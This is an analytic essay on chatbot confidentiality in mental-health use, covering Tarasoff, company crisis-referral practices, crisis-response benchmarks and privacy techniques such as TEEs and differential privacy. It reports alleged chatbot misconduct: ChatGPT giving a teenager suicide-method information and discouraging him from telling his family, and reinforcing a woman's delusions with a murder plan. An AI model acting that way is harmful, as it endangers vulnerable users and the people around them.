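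A therapist usually has to ask questions before she knows whether an exception to confidentiality applies. Shah and colleagues had four licensed therapists write statements so alarming that a US therapist would have to pause therapy and assess whether to report or intervene. The statements covered suicide, threats to others, domestic violence, psychosis, inappropriate behaviour towards children and neglect of dependent adults. The teacher who drives her husband to his night shifts said nothing so explicit. Her therapist would still ask who looks after the nine-year-old during the drive and whether the teacher drinks beforehand, and might have to report the answers. A chatbot could ask the same questions, but mandatory reporting laws don't apply to it.

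### *Tarasoff v. Regents*

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Moore's superior then told staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and that October Poddar killed her.

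Her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that if a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," Justice Tobriner wrote. The court decided only that the parents could sue the therapists and the university, not whether Moore had been negligent, and the case settled before trial.

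Justice Clark dissented, arguing that violent people would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts if they knew a therapist might report them, and that therapists afraid of being sued would have too many patients committed. He thought the duty could therefore cause more violence than it prevented.

Many US states adopted some version of this duty to protect, while others only permit therapists to give a warning. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court refused to create such a duty. California's legislature narrowed the state's rule in 1985, so that therapists are liable only if a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

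*Tarasoff* concerned danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend its duty to warn to the parents of a patient who had killed herself. A therapist must still treat a suicidal client competently. The law generally allows her to break confidence to save the client's life, but she has more discretion than when a client threatens someone else.

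### What a clinician does about suicidal thoughts

If a client says "I can't do this any more" and turns out to mean living, the therapist asks her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that asking this question prompts suicidal thoughts. The therapist then asks about a plan (whether she has thought about how and when), means (whether she has what she would need) and intent (whether she expects to act, and what has stopped her so far). Earlier attempts and heavy drinking increase the concern.

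Many people who think about suicide have no plan and don't intend to act. For them, breaking confidence would do little good and might end the therapy. The therapist and client can instead agree on a safety plan, which Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes as a short guide to the client's warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact and ways to make her surroundings safer. In a 2018 study, Stanley and colleagues found that 3.0% of patients at US veterans' emergency departments who made a safety plan and got follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour within six months, compared with 5.3% of those who got usual care. Patients weren't assigned at random, and the calls may account for some of the difference.

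If the danger looks immediate and the client can't keep to a safety plan, the therapist will usually ask the client to ring a relative or go to hospital. The therapist contacts somebody without the client's consent only if that fails, and then tells that person only what they need to know. A chatbot can ask about plan, means and intent and help write a safety plan, but it can't stay with the client in person until a relative arrives.

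### What chatbot companies do

| | Therapist | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices the risk | The therapist | Automated systems, then trained reviewers | Automated systems; reviewers for severe threats |
| What the person at risk gets | An assessment and a safety plan | Local helplines and encouragement to contact someone | A banner with helplines and a safety-plan tool |
| Who else may learn of a suicide risk | Family or emergency services, if necessary | A teenager's linked parent, or a contact the adult user has chosen | No routine alert |
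| Who else may learn of a threat to others | The victim or police, depending on state law | Police, if the risk is imminent and credible | Police, if Anthropic thinks it necessary to prevent serious harm |

OpenAI introduced most of its measures after lawsuits over suicides. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies causing his death, saying that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms by getting around the safeguards. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides. Megan Garcia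 had already sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case in January 2026.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued the company. In it, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A week later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that OpenAI was starting to route conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently.

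Parents came next. They can link their account to a teenager's, and though they can't read the chats, they may get an alert if an automated system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a minor was in imminent danger and OpenAI couldn't reach the parents, it would contact the authorities. Adults got an optional version the following May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

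1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation herself.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message contains no details from the chat.

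This is closer to a therapist's practice than calling the police, because the user chooses the contact in advance and gets a chance to speak first. But it doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate, and some people confide in chatbots because they are lonely.

Anthropic relies on referring users to helplines. A small model separate from Claude scans conversations and shows a helpline banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. The banner can also appear when someone is worried about a friend or is writing fiction about suicide. Anthropic says it would rather offer support nobody needs than miss a person who could use it. Dismissing the banner doesn't affect the user's account, and the helplines receive nothing from the chat.

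### A company that had flagged the attacker

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the shooting, in which eight people died and 27 were injured, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that OpenAI had closed it after human review. According to the letter, the company saw no "credible and imminent planning", didn't tell the police, and discovered the attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name.

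By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing before the company will consider a referral, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. That judgment is easier to make now that the account's owner has killed people, and it doesn't show how many harmless people OpenAI would also refer to the police under the looser criteria.

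Moore believed that his patient was dangerous and told the campus police, but OpenAI's reviewers had only text from someone they had never met and couldn't question. Courts applying *Tarasoff* judge a therapist by the standards of her profession, and reviewers of chatbot conversations have no comparable profession. The *Tarasoff* duty also arose from the relationship between therapist and patient, so it doesn't automatically extend to a company and its users.

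*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) commits the company to notifying police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It mentions no such referral for suicide, so it distinguishes suicide from threats to others roughly as California's courts did for therapists. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but didn't say how many had led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

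One of the two news stories OpenAI cited in support is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or played along with a fantasy.

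Anthropic reported at least two users to police in the late summer and autumn of 2026. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. An automated system flagged the messages, reviewers passed them to the police, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff says she told investigators that she uses AI like a diary. Another user, in San Francisco, named Anthropic's chief executive as his target and claimed to have bought a rifle. He later said he had been joking, and police hadn't arrested him as of early September.

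Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, accepts that Anthropic may have been right to report both, but objects that it doesn't publish its threshold for reporting or say who decides. In the San Francisco case, the man wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic didn't notify the police until nine the following Tuesday morning, which was a long delay if the threat was serious enough to report.

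Even a good referral system can't make up for a model that helps a user plan suicide or violence. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

### How well the models respond

Models do best on single, explicit messages. Shah and colleagues sent their therapists' statements to six models in 2025 and had clinicians check each reply for five things, including whether it named the danger. Claude 3.7 named the danger every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 out of 1, but GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Grok scored below 0.5. GPT-4.1 expressed empathy in every reply, so a test of empathy alone would not have shown that it often failed to name the danger. It told a user who heard voices telling her "to do awful things" that it was sorry and couldn't provide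 the support she needed.

Anthropic's own results from December 2025 show how much harder a conversation is than one message. The figures are the share of cases in which each model responded appropriately:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
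| Taking over a real conversation begun by an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models are nearly equal in the top row but differ more in the rest of the table. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions Claude normally gets. The tests cover only the model's replies, so the crisis banner doesn't affect the results.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so it's hard to know what a 91% score from an automated grader means.

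Newer independent tests still find large gaps. *DistressBench* (October 2026) tested 25 frontier models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Models often recognised a crisis but left out part of the response it called for. In 15.9% of the conversations where it recognised the danger, even the strongest model failed to direct the user to help as the clinicians had specified. Average scores were 74.2% for single messages and 68.5% for longer conversations. According to *DistressBench*, a test that only counts refusals can't detect these omissions, because the model may have refused nothing and said nothing harmful.

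*SAFE-Teen* (November 2026) tested chatbots with simulated teenagers who varied in how much they disclosed and sometimes pushed back. Instructions telling the chatbot that it was talking to a teenager cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But chatbots still failed 52% of the time to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, which include statements like "I can't do this any more."

Models also overestimate urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots with 50 clinicians on 112 written cases. The chatbots recognised most emergencies but often overestimated the urgency of less urgent cases. In an earlier study, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, none directly answered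 the most dangerous questions, but they didn't meaningfully distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle. Clinicians ask about plan, means and intent because many clients are in that middle range.

### Why most alarms are false

Few users are in danger in any given week, so even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that this was 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users at the time. All other figures in the following example are hypothetical.

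Take a million users, of whom 1,500 show such signs. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of them, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it leaves alone 99% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. So

share of alarms that are true = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) = 1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 12%

A company can improve on this by having people check the alarms, or by setting the detector to react only to very clear cases. Both cost it some of the people it wants to find:

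| Hypothetical system, per million users | People flagged | True cases | False alarms | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 11,335 | 1,350 (12%) | 9,985 | 150 |
| The same, with reviewers who keep 90% of true cases and 5% of false ones | 1,714 | 1,215 (71%) | 499 | 285 |
| A stricter detector (50% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity) | 850 | 750 (88%) | 100 | 750 |

Human review looks like the best of these options apart from the number of staff it needs. The original detector would flag about nine million people a week among 800 million users. Spending five minutes on each would take roughly 19,000 full-time reviewers. A small team can review only the cases that pass a much stricter filter, or only users who have signed up for alerts.

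With a 12% hit rate, there are about seven false alarms for every true one. That is acceptable for a gentle message if it helps one suicidal person more than it bothers seven others. Most of the seven only have to dismiss a banner, though someone who wanted to talk about her manager may take the hotline number as a sign that she has said something wrong. The same hit rate is much harder to justify for sending police, who can frighten or humiliate the person, take her to hospital against her will, or misread the situation with a weapon drawn. Seven people in no danger would face those risks for every one who is in danger. Even the "true cases" here are people whose chats show signs of planning, and a therapist might help most of them without calling anyone.

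Rare events also make a detector hard to audit. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health AI, sensibly counts a failure only if neither the model nor a separate banner offered crisis resources. Its clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations to estimate how often the whole system misses someone. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no failures in 600 would put the true rate below 0.5% of all conversations. But if only 0.15% of conversations involved suicide risk, a system that missed every one would still have a failure rate below 0.5%, and there would be a 41% chance that the sample contained no such conversation. A mental-health product has a larger share of users at risk, so the check works better there than on a general-purpose chatbot.

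### Saving lives and silencing people

The argument for monitoring rests mostly on individual cases. If OpenAI had told the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, the police might have prevented the shooting, though Poddar's case shows that police can question a dangerous person and let him go. The 200 referrals may have stopped attacks, but OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show it. Some evidence supports using helplines and safety plans to prevent suicide, but it comes mainly from people who called a helpline or were already in a clinic, and we don't know how many people who see a helpline banner call.

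Better evidence that fear of being reported keeps people quiet comes from human care. Blanchard and Farber studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and 70% said they had feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. In a 1997 experiment by Ford and colleagues, 562 teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor. Of those promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would come back, compared with 62% of those told about the exceptions. Explaining the limits therefore discouraged some teenagers, but most still said they would return.

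Justice Clark's prediction has had one direct test. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across US states as they adopted mandatory duties to warn, and estimated in 2014 that the laws raised homicides by about 5%. I would expect a much smaller effect if patients' silence were the only cause, since therapy clients commit a small share of homicides.

States also changed their policing and sentencing in those decades, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the duty.

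None of these studies involved chatbots, and the effect on their users could be smaller or larger. Many users don't know that anyone might read their chats, so fear can't deter them yet. That could change as more arrests reach the news, and people who chose a chatbot because they were afraid to tell a person are the most likely to fall silent. A company could limit the damage by explaining, before a user confides in its chatbot, what would lead it to show a banner, message a relative or call the police. Companies are under more pressure to report too much than too little, because an attack by a user they had flagged makes headlines, while there is no record of the users who decide not to mention their suicidal thoughts.

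## Technical ways to protect what is disclosed

OpenAI can open users' conversations, which lets its reviewers read flagged ones but also exposes the conversations to intruders and court orders. Technical measures can reduce how many people can read a disclosure. Three of them protect the conversation itself: running the model on the user's device, running it in sealed hardware that the operator can't read, and storing nothing after the reply is sent.

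Three more methods mainly protect records intended for research or training. De-identification removes or replaces details that could identify the person a text is about. Federated learning trains a shared model while the records stay at each clinic. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so the finished model reveals little about any one person.

In the table, "yes" means that the measure removes most of the threat if it works as designed.

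| Threat | Own device | Sealed hardware | Zero retention | De-identification | Federated learning | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Advertisers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Intruders at the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Courts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
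| Other users of a trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Someone holding the phone | No | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these measures stops a husband who knows the code to his wife's phone from reading her chats. To prevent that, she has to lock the app or delete the chats. Courts can also order her to hand over whatever is still on the phone. Even when nobody else can read the conversations, an app can still give advertisers a list of its users, as BetterHelp did.

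### A model on the user's or clinic's own device

The user downloads the model, which then runs entirely on her phone or computer. An evaluator can check this by switching off the network and seeing whether the chatbot still answers. The app could still upload the conversation later, so the evaluator should also check what it sends when the network comes back.

The main constraint is memory. A model needs roughly

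memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

where the parameters are the model's internal numbers. At 16 bits each, three billion parameters take up 6 GB, too much for many phones. Developers therefore round each number to 4 bits, which cuts this to 1.5 GB and costs some accuracy. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI*, put the real requirement at 1.5 to 2 GB, and cite speeds of 5 to 15 tokens per second on modern phones for models of about this size. A reply of 200 tokens would take between 13 and 40 seconds.

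Bandara and colleagues built an app for people with strong reasons to fear a record, such as soldiers who think a commanding officer might see it. Three small models on the phone each assess what the patient says, and the app combines their answers into a suggested diagnosis. The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of their earlier, server-based system. But that system also used open models, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a clinic would lose by not using one of the strongest commercial models.

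*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (Xue, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available measure of that loss in counselling. The paper's model, MindChat, has eight billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop. Four postgraduates with expertise in psychology gave it an average of 1.75 out of a possible 2.25, compared with 1.91 for DeepSeek, 1.76 for Gemini, 1.67 for ChatGPT and 1.27 for the untuned model that MindChat started from. Special training therefore closed most of the gap between the untuned model and DeepSeek, leaving MindChat about 8% below DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced these competitors, so the current gap is unknown. MindChat came first when GPT-4o graded the models, which is another reason to distrust automatic graders.

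Even smaller models can help clinicians. *coTherapist* (Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a system with one billion parameters that needs less than 2 GB and answers therapists' questions using passages from textbooks and manuals. Another language model scored it 3.2 out of 4 for therapist-like behaviour, compared with 1.6 for the untuned model and 3.5 for humans. Twenty psychologists and psychology students rated its answers 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3.6 for completeness. Adhikary and colleagues deliberately left large models out of the comparison, and they advise against using the system directly with clients.

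A small model may perform as well as a larger one on a narrow task. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) had open models read transcripts of real sessions and judge whether the therapist had followed the treatment manual. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers on items the therapist handled properly and the share on items the therapist didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A model with nine billion parameters scored 0.72, and one with 26 billion scored 0.67 in the same set-up. However, only 30 sessions had expert ratings for comparison, and 0.72 is too low for a model to replace a supervisor.

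None of these studies shows how a small model performs in a long conversation in which a client becomes suicidal or keeps insisting on a false belief. A clinic that wants a local model should run its tests for sycophancy and crisis response on the exact compressed version it plans to install. The clinic also becomes responsible for updates, backups and device security, which a chatbot company would otherwise handle.

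### Sealed hardware

The strongest models are too large for a phone, so the message has to go to a server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a server's hardware whose contents the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. It works roughly like this:

1. The processor encrypts the memory that the model's program uses, with a key the operator can't get at.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the program, a number that changes if anyone alters the code.
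3. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
4. The user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
5. If they match, the app encrypts the message so that only the sealed program can open it. The reply comes back the same way.

The ACLU of Oregon, a civil-liberties group, argues that a system for protecting what users disclose needs three properties together. Data must not leave the machine, the software must be exactly what the user expects, and the user's app must be able to confirm the machine's state remotely, which engineers call attestation. Without attestation, a company could secretly run a second version of the program that keeps copies of the data.

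Several consumer chatbots now work this way. Meta's Incognito Chat runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips that support this method. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), it handles only text, and its web searches aren't linked to the user's identity. *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reports that the browser company Brave added a similar option to its assistant, Leo, in October 2026. Brave also sends messages through a protocol that separates the user's internet address from what she wrote. The option came with only one model, an open-weight one (anyone can download it), so users who want this protection have less choice.

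WhatsApp uses sealed hardware for AI features such as message summaries. Before launch, the security firm Trail of Bits found several vulnerabilities that broke the promised privacy, and Meta has patched them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability." For example, if the fingerprint covers the program but not a settings file that the program reads, someone could change the settings to make the approved program leak messages, and the fingerprint would still match.

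Incognito Chat also has known gaps. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz lists unencrypted memory on the graphics chips, unencrypted links between them, and limited access for outside researchers who want to check Meta's claims. He still thinks the design is right, because the remaining attacks take skill and effort, whereas chats on an ordinary service can be obtained with "a casual subpoena".

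Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it, so the user has to trust the manufacturer instead of the cloud company. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* concludes that TEEs don't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a conversation hold the keys. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, also doubt that TEEs resolve this conflict, and are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device.

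Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid this reliance on hardware. It lets a server do calculations on encrypted numbers, such as adding them, without decrypting them. The server could in principle run the model on an encrypted message and return an encrypted reply. NYU DETAIL's *AI Assistants* rates this method as equal to end-to-end encryption for confidentiality, but considers it far from practical for AI models because it needs so much computation.

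### Deletion without retention

With zero data retention, the company decrypts the message, runs the model, sends the reply, and stores neither the message nor the reply. The user has to trust the company, because it can read the message while processing it, which sealed hardware would prevent. But an intruder or court that later gains access to the company's servers will find no copy of the exchange.

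OpenAI offers zero retention to businesses that use its models through the API, subject to its approval. Otherwise, it keeps logs for up to 30 days by default. Even with approval, some features can store data, including saved conversations, uploaded files and hosted agents. A temporary cache can last up to 24 hours, and OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

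Zero data retention has become harder to get with the strongest models, because some misuse can be detected only across many messages. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day retention rule with Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI announced in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system automatically looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a risk.

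To use this system with zero retention, a therapy company has to set up its own storage. OpenAI then retains nothing, but the company still has the conversations, which thieves could try to steal and lawyers could request.

Anthropic has since announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. It was due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible organisations can get zero retention with Fable models for internal business applications. A clinic that uses a Fable model to write up notes might qualify, but a therapy chatbot for the public probably wouldn't.

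Zero retention also removes the memory that many users value. A product can instead keep the history on the user's phone and send it with each new message, but this makes the phone a more valuable target for theft.

### De-identification

A de-identification tool searches a text for names, places, dates and similar details, and removes them or replaces them with labels. In *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025), researchers replaced such details by hand in 77 therapy transcripts, using labels such as HUSBAND, HOMETOWN and YEAR. A label is better than a blank because the reader still knows the client was talking about her husband.

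Tools that do this automatically can look more reliable than they are. Suppose a tool removes each identifier with probability 0.98, and a transcript has 40 of them. If the errors are independent, the probability that it removes all 40 is

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 = 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

So only about 34 of 77 such transcripts would come out clean, and more than half would keep at least one identifier. To clean 95% of them, the tool would have to catch about 99.87% of identifiers. In practice, errors tend to cluster. For example, a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time. More transcripts would therefore come out clean than calculated, but those that didn't could contain the same name 20 times.

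A psychiatric narrative can still identify a patient after every name is removed. *Anonpsy* (2026) uses a five-point scale of re-identification risk for these narratives. A text scores 3 if it contains no explicit identifiers but a knowledgeable insider might suspect that it is about a particular patient. It scores 4 if it also has a concrete detail, such as an exact date, a place or a rare event. The teacher's message would probably score at least 3 even without her husband's name, since a colleague might recognise the indirect identifiers. *Anonpsy* rewrites the narrative instead of only deleting names, while trying to preserve its psychiatrically important content. In one illustrative case, all five psychiatrists judged its version less recognisable than a language model's ordinary rewrite.

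Rewriting suits research and training better than live support, where clients often need to discuss the details that identify them. Names are an exception. A program on the user's device could replace "Daniel Marsh" with HUSBAND before sending the message and restore the name in the reply. Researchers can also de-identify transcripts before giving them to a model, as Pillai and colleagues did.

### Federated learning

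A single clinic may have too few transcripts to train a good model, and may not be allowed to send them elsewhere. With federated learning, a central server sends each clinic a copy of the model. Each clinic trains its copy on its own records and returns only the changed numbers. The server combines them as

*θ* = (*n*₁/*n*)*θ*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*θ*₂ + …

where *θ*₁ stands for the first clinic's numbers, *n*₁ for the amount of data it has, and *n* for the total. It sends the result back, and the process repeats.

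MindChat is a simulated example. Xue and colleagues divided 5,700 invented counselling sessions among ten imaginary sites, one for each topic, and ran 100 rounds of training. In a smaller test, a model trained on 100 sessions from one site scored 1.99 out of 2.25. Training across six sites raised the score to 2.06 when their sessions covered the same topic and to 2.13 when the topics differed. GPT-4o was again the grader, so the order is more informative than the exact scores. If that order holds, clinics with different kinds of clients have the most to gain from training a model together.

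Federated learning keeps the transcripts at the clinics, but the model updates that the clinics share still contain information about the transcripts. Someone who sees one clinic's update can sometimes reconstruct part of the text behind it, and the finished model can memorise passages, as in ordinary training.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a finished model. The training procedure first caps the influence that one person's records can have, then adds enough random noise to hide an influence of that size. The guarantee is

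Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

- *D* is the full set of training records, and *D*′ is the same set without one person's records. The guarantee must also hold with the two swapped.
- *M* is the training procedure, noise included, and *M*(*D*) is the model it produces from *D*.
- *S* is any set of possible results, such as all models that complete "my husband, Daniel" with "Marsh".
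- Pr is the probability of getting a result in that set, and *e* is about 2.718.
- ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's records can change that probability. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the teacher's conversations were in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. The observer then studies the finished model. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any result is at most *e*¹ ≈ 2.718 times as likely with her records as without them, so the odds can rise to at most 0.0101 × 2.718 ≈ 0.0275. As a probability, that is 0.0275 / 1.0275, or about 2.7%. With ε = 3 the ceiling would be about 17%, and with ε = 10 it would be over 99%, so the guarantee would offer almost no protection.

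An evaluator should therefore ask for the value of ε and what it covers. If ε = 1 applies to each conversation and the teacher has had 30 conversations, the guarantee for her as a person weakens to ε = 30. The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from inferring her condition from clues in what she types next year, because the model can learn what those clues mean from other people's records.

Noise makes a model less accurate, especially about experiences that few clients share. The MindChat paper reports little loss in quality, but the privacy gain in its tests was also small. The tests used three attacks that try to tell whether a conversation was in the training data. Each attack's score is how often it ranks a conversation that was in the data above one that wasn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Noise set for ε = 1 lowered the most successful attack's score from 0.737 to 0.725, but another attack's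 score rose from 0.692 to 0.695. These results don't support the paper's claim of a consistent improvement across all three attacks.

The stated ε of 1 is also doubtful. Xue and colleagues' formula sets the noise for a single update, but each site sends 100. Privacy losses add up across updates, and simply summing them would give a total ε of 100. More careful accounting gives a lower total, though still well above 1.

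### Secrecy without a duty

All these measures limit who can read a disclosure, but they don't give anyone a duty to the client. A therapist must keep a client's disclosures confidential and is accountable for how she uses them. If a model on a phone encourages the client with the silent sister to cut off her family, no professional has heard the conversation, and there is no one for a licensing board to discipline.

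Strong secrecy can make it harder to hold a company responsible. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting can use the attacker's logs because the company had them. If only the user can open the conversations and the user dies, evidence of a chatbot's bad advice may exist only on the user's device.

These measures are more useful in a clinician's tool, because a therapist already owes the client confidentiality and a local model or sealed hardware helps her keep it.

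### Crisis monitoring in a sealed conversation

A company can't warn anyone about a message it can't read, but OpenAI has said it wants both privacy and monitoring. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes its plan to make chats inaccessible to anyone but the user, "even OpenAI", while automated systems look for safety problems and may pass threats to someone's life to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* compares this to the exceptions to a legal privilege. But if a reviewer can open a flagged chat, the system must have a way to open chats, which a court or an intruder may try to use.

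Sending the company only a risk signal, as Private Safety Processing does, avoids that problem, but a reviewer who sees only "self-harm, severe" can't tell a suicide plan from a chapter of a novel. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations he says only the user can read. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his proposal that companies should monitor their models for bad tendencies instead of monitoring users. That could catch a model that encourages suicide, but it wouldn't help a suicidal person who needs another human being even though the chatbot behaves well.

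An app can partly protect what users disclose by checking messages for risk on the user's own device. A small model reads each message before the app encrypts it. If the model detects a possible risk, the phone shows a helpline, opens the user's safety plan or offers to message someone she trusts. Nothing leaves the phone unless she agrees.

Phones can already run language models that check for signs of mental-health problems. *Menta* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapted a four-billion-parameter model to detect signs of depression, stress and suicidality, and ran it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max in about 3 GB of memory. The model beat 13-billion-parameter models on depression and stress, but the researchers don't claim the same for suicidality, which matters most here. They trained it on social-media posts, which may differ from what people tell a chatbot. *MoPHES* (2025) combines a similar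 check with a counselling chatbot on the same phone. It uses a separate model for each, and its developers hope to merge them to save resources.

Most alarms would still be false, as with any detector of rare events, but the user could dismiss a false alarm in a moment and nobody else would learn of it. However, no trained person could check the alarm or notice that the user had dismissed it. If the phone reported alarms without the user's consent, the conversation would no longer be private, and people who feared being reported could switch to a chatbot without the check. An on-device check would also do little to protect other people, because a person planning an attack can close the banner.

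## Which uses to allow, on what evidence and with what consent

Before a clinic or regulator allows a chatbot for treatment, it needs to know whether people who use it get better, and whether they improve more than they would have with something else. A chatbot can keep conversations perfectly private and still not help its users. High empathy scores aren't enough to show that it helps, though they would be encouraging if empathy reliably led to recovery.

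### Whether empathy makes people better

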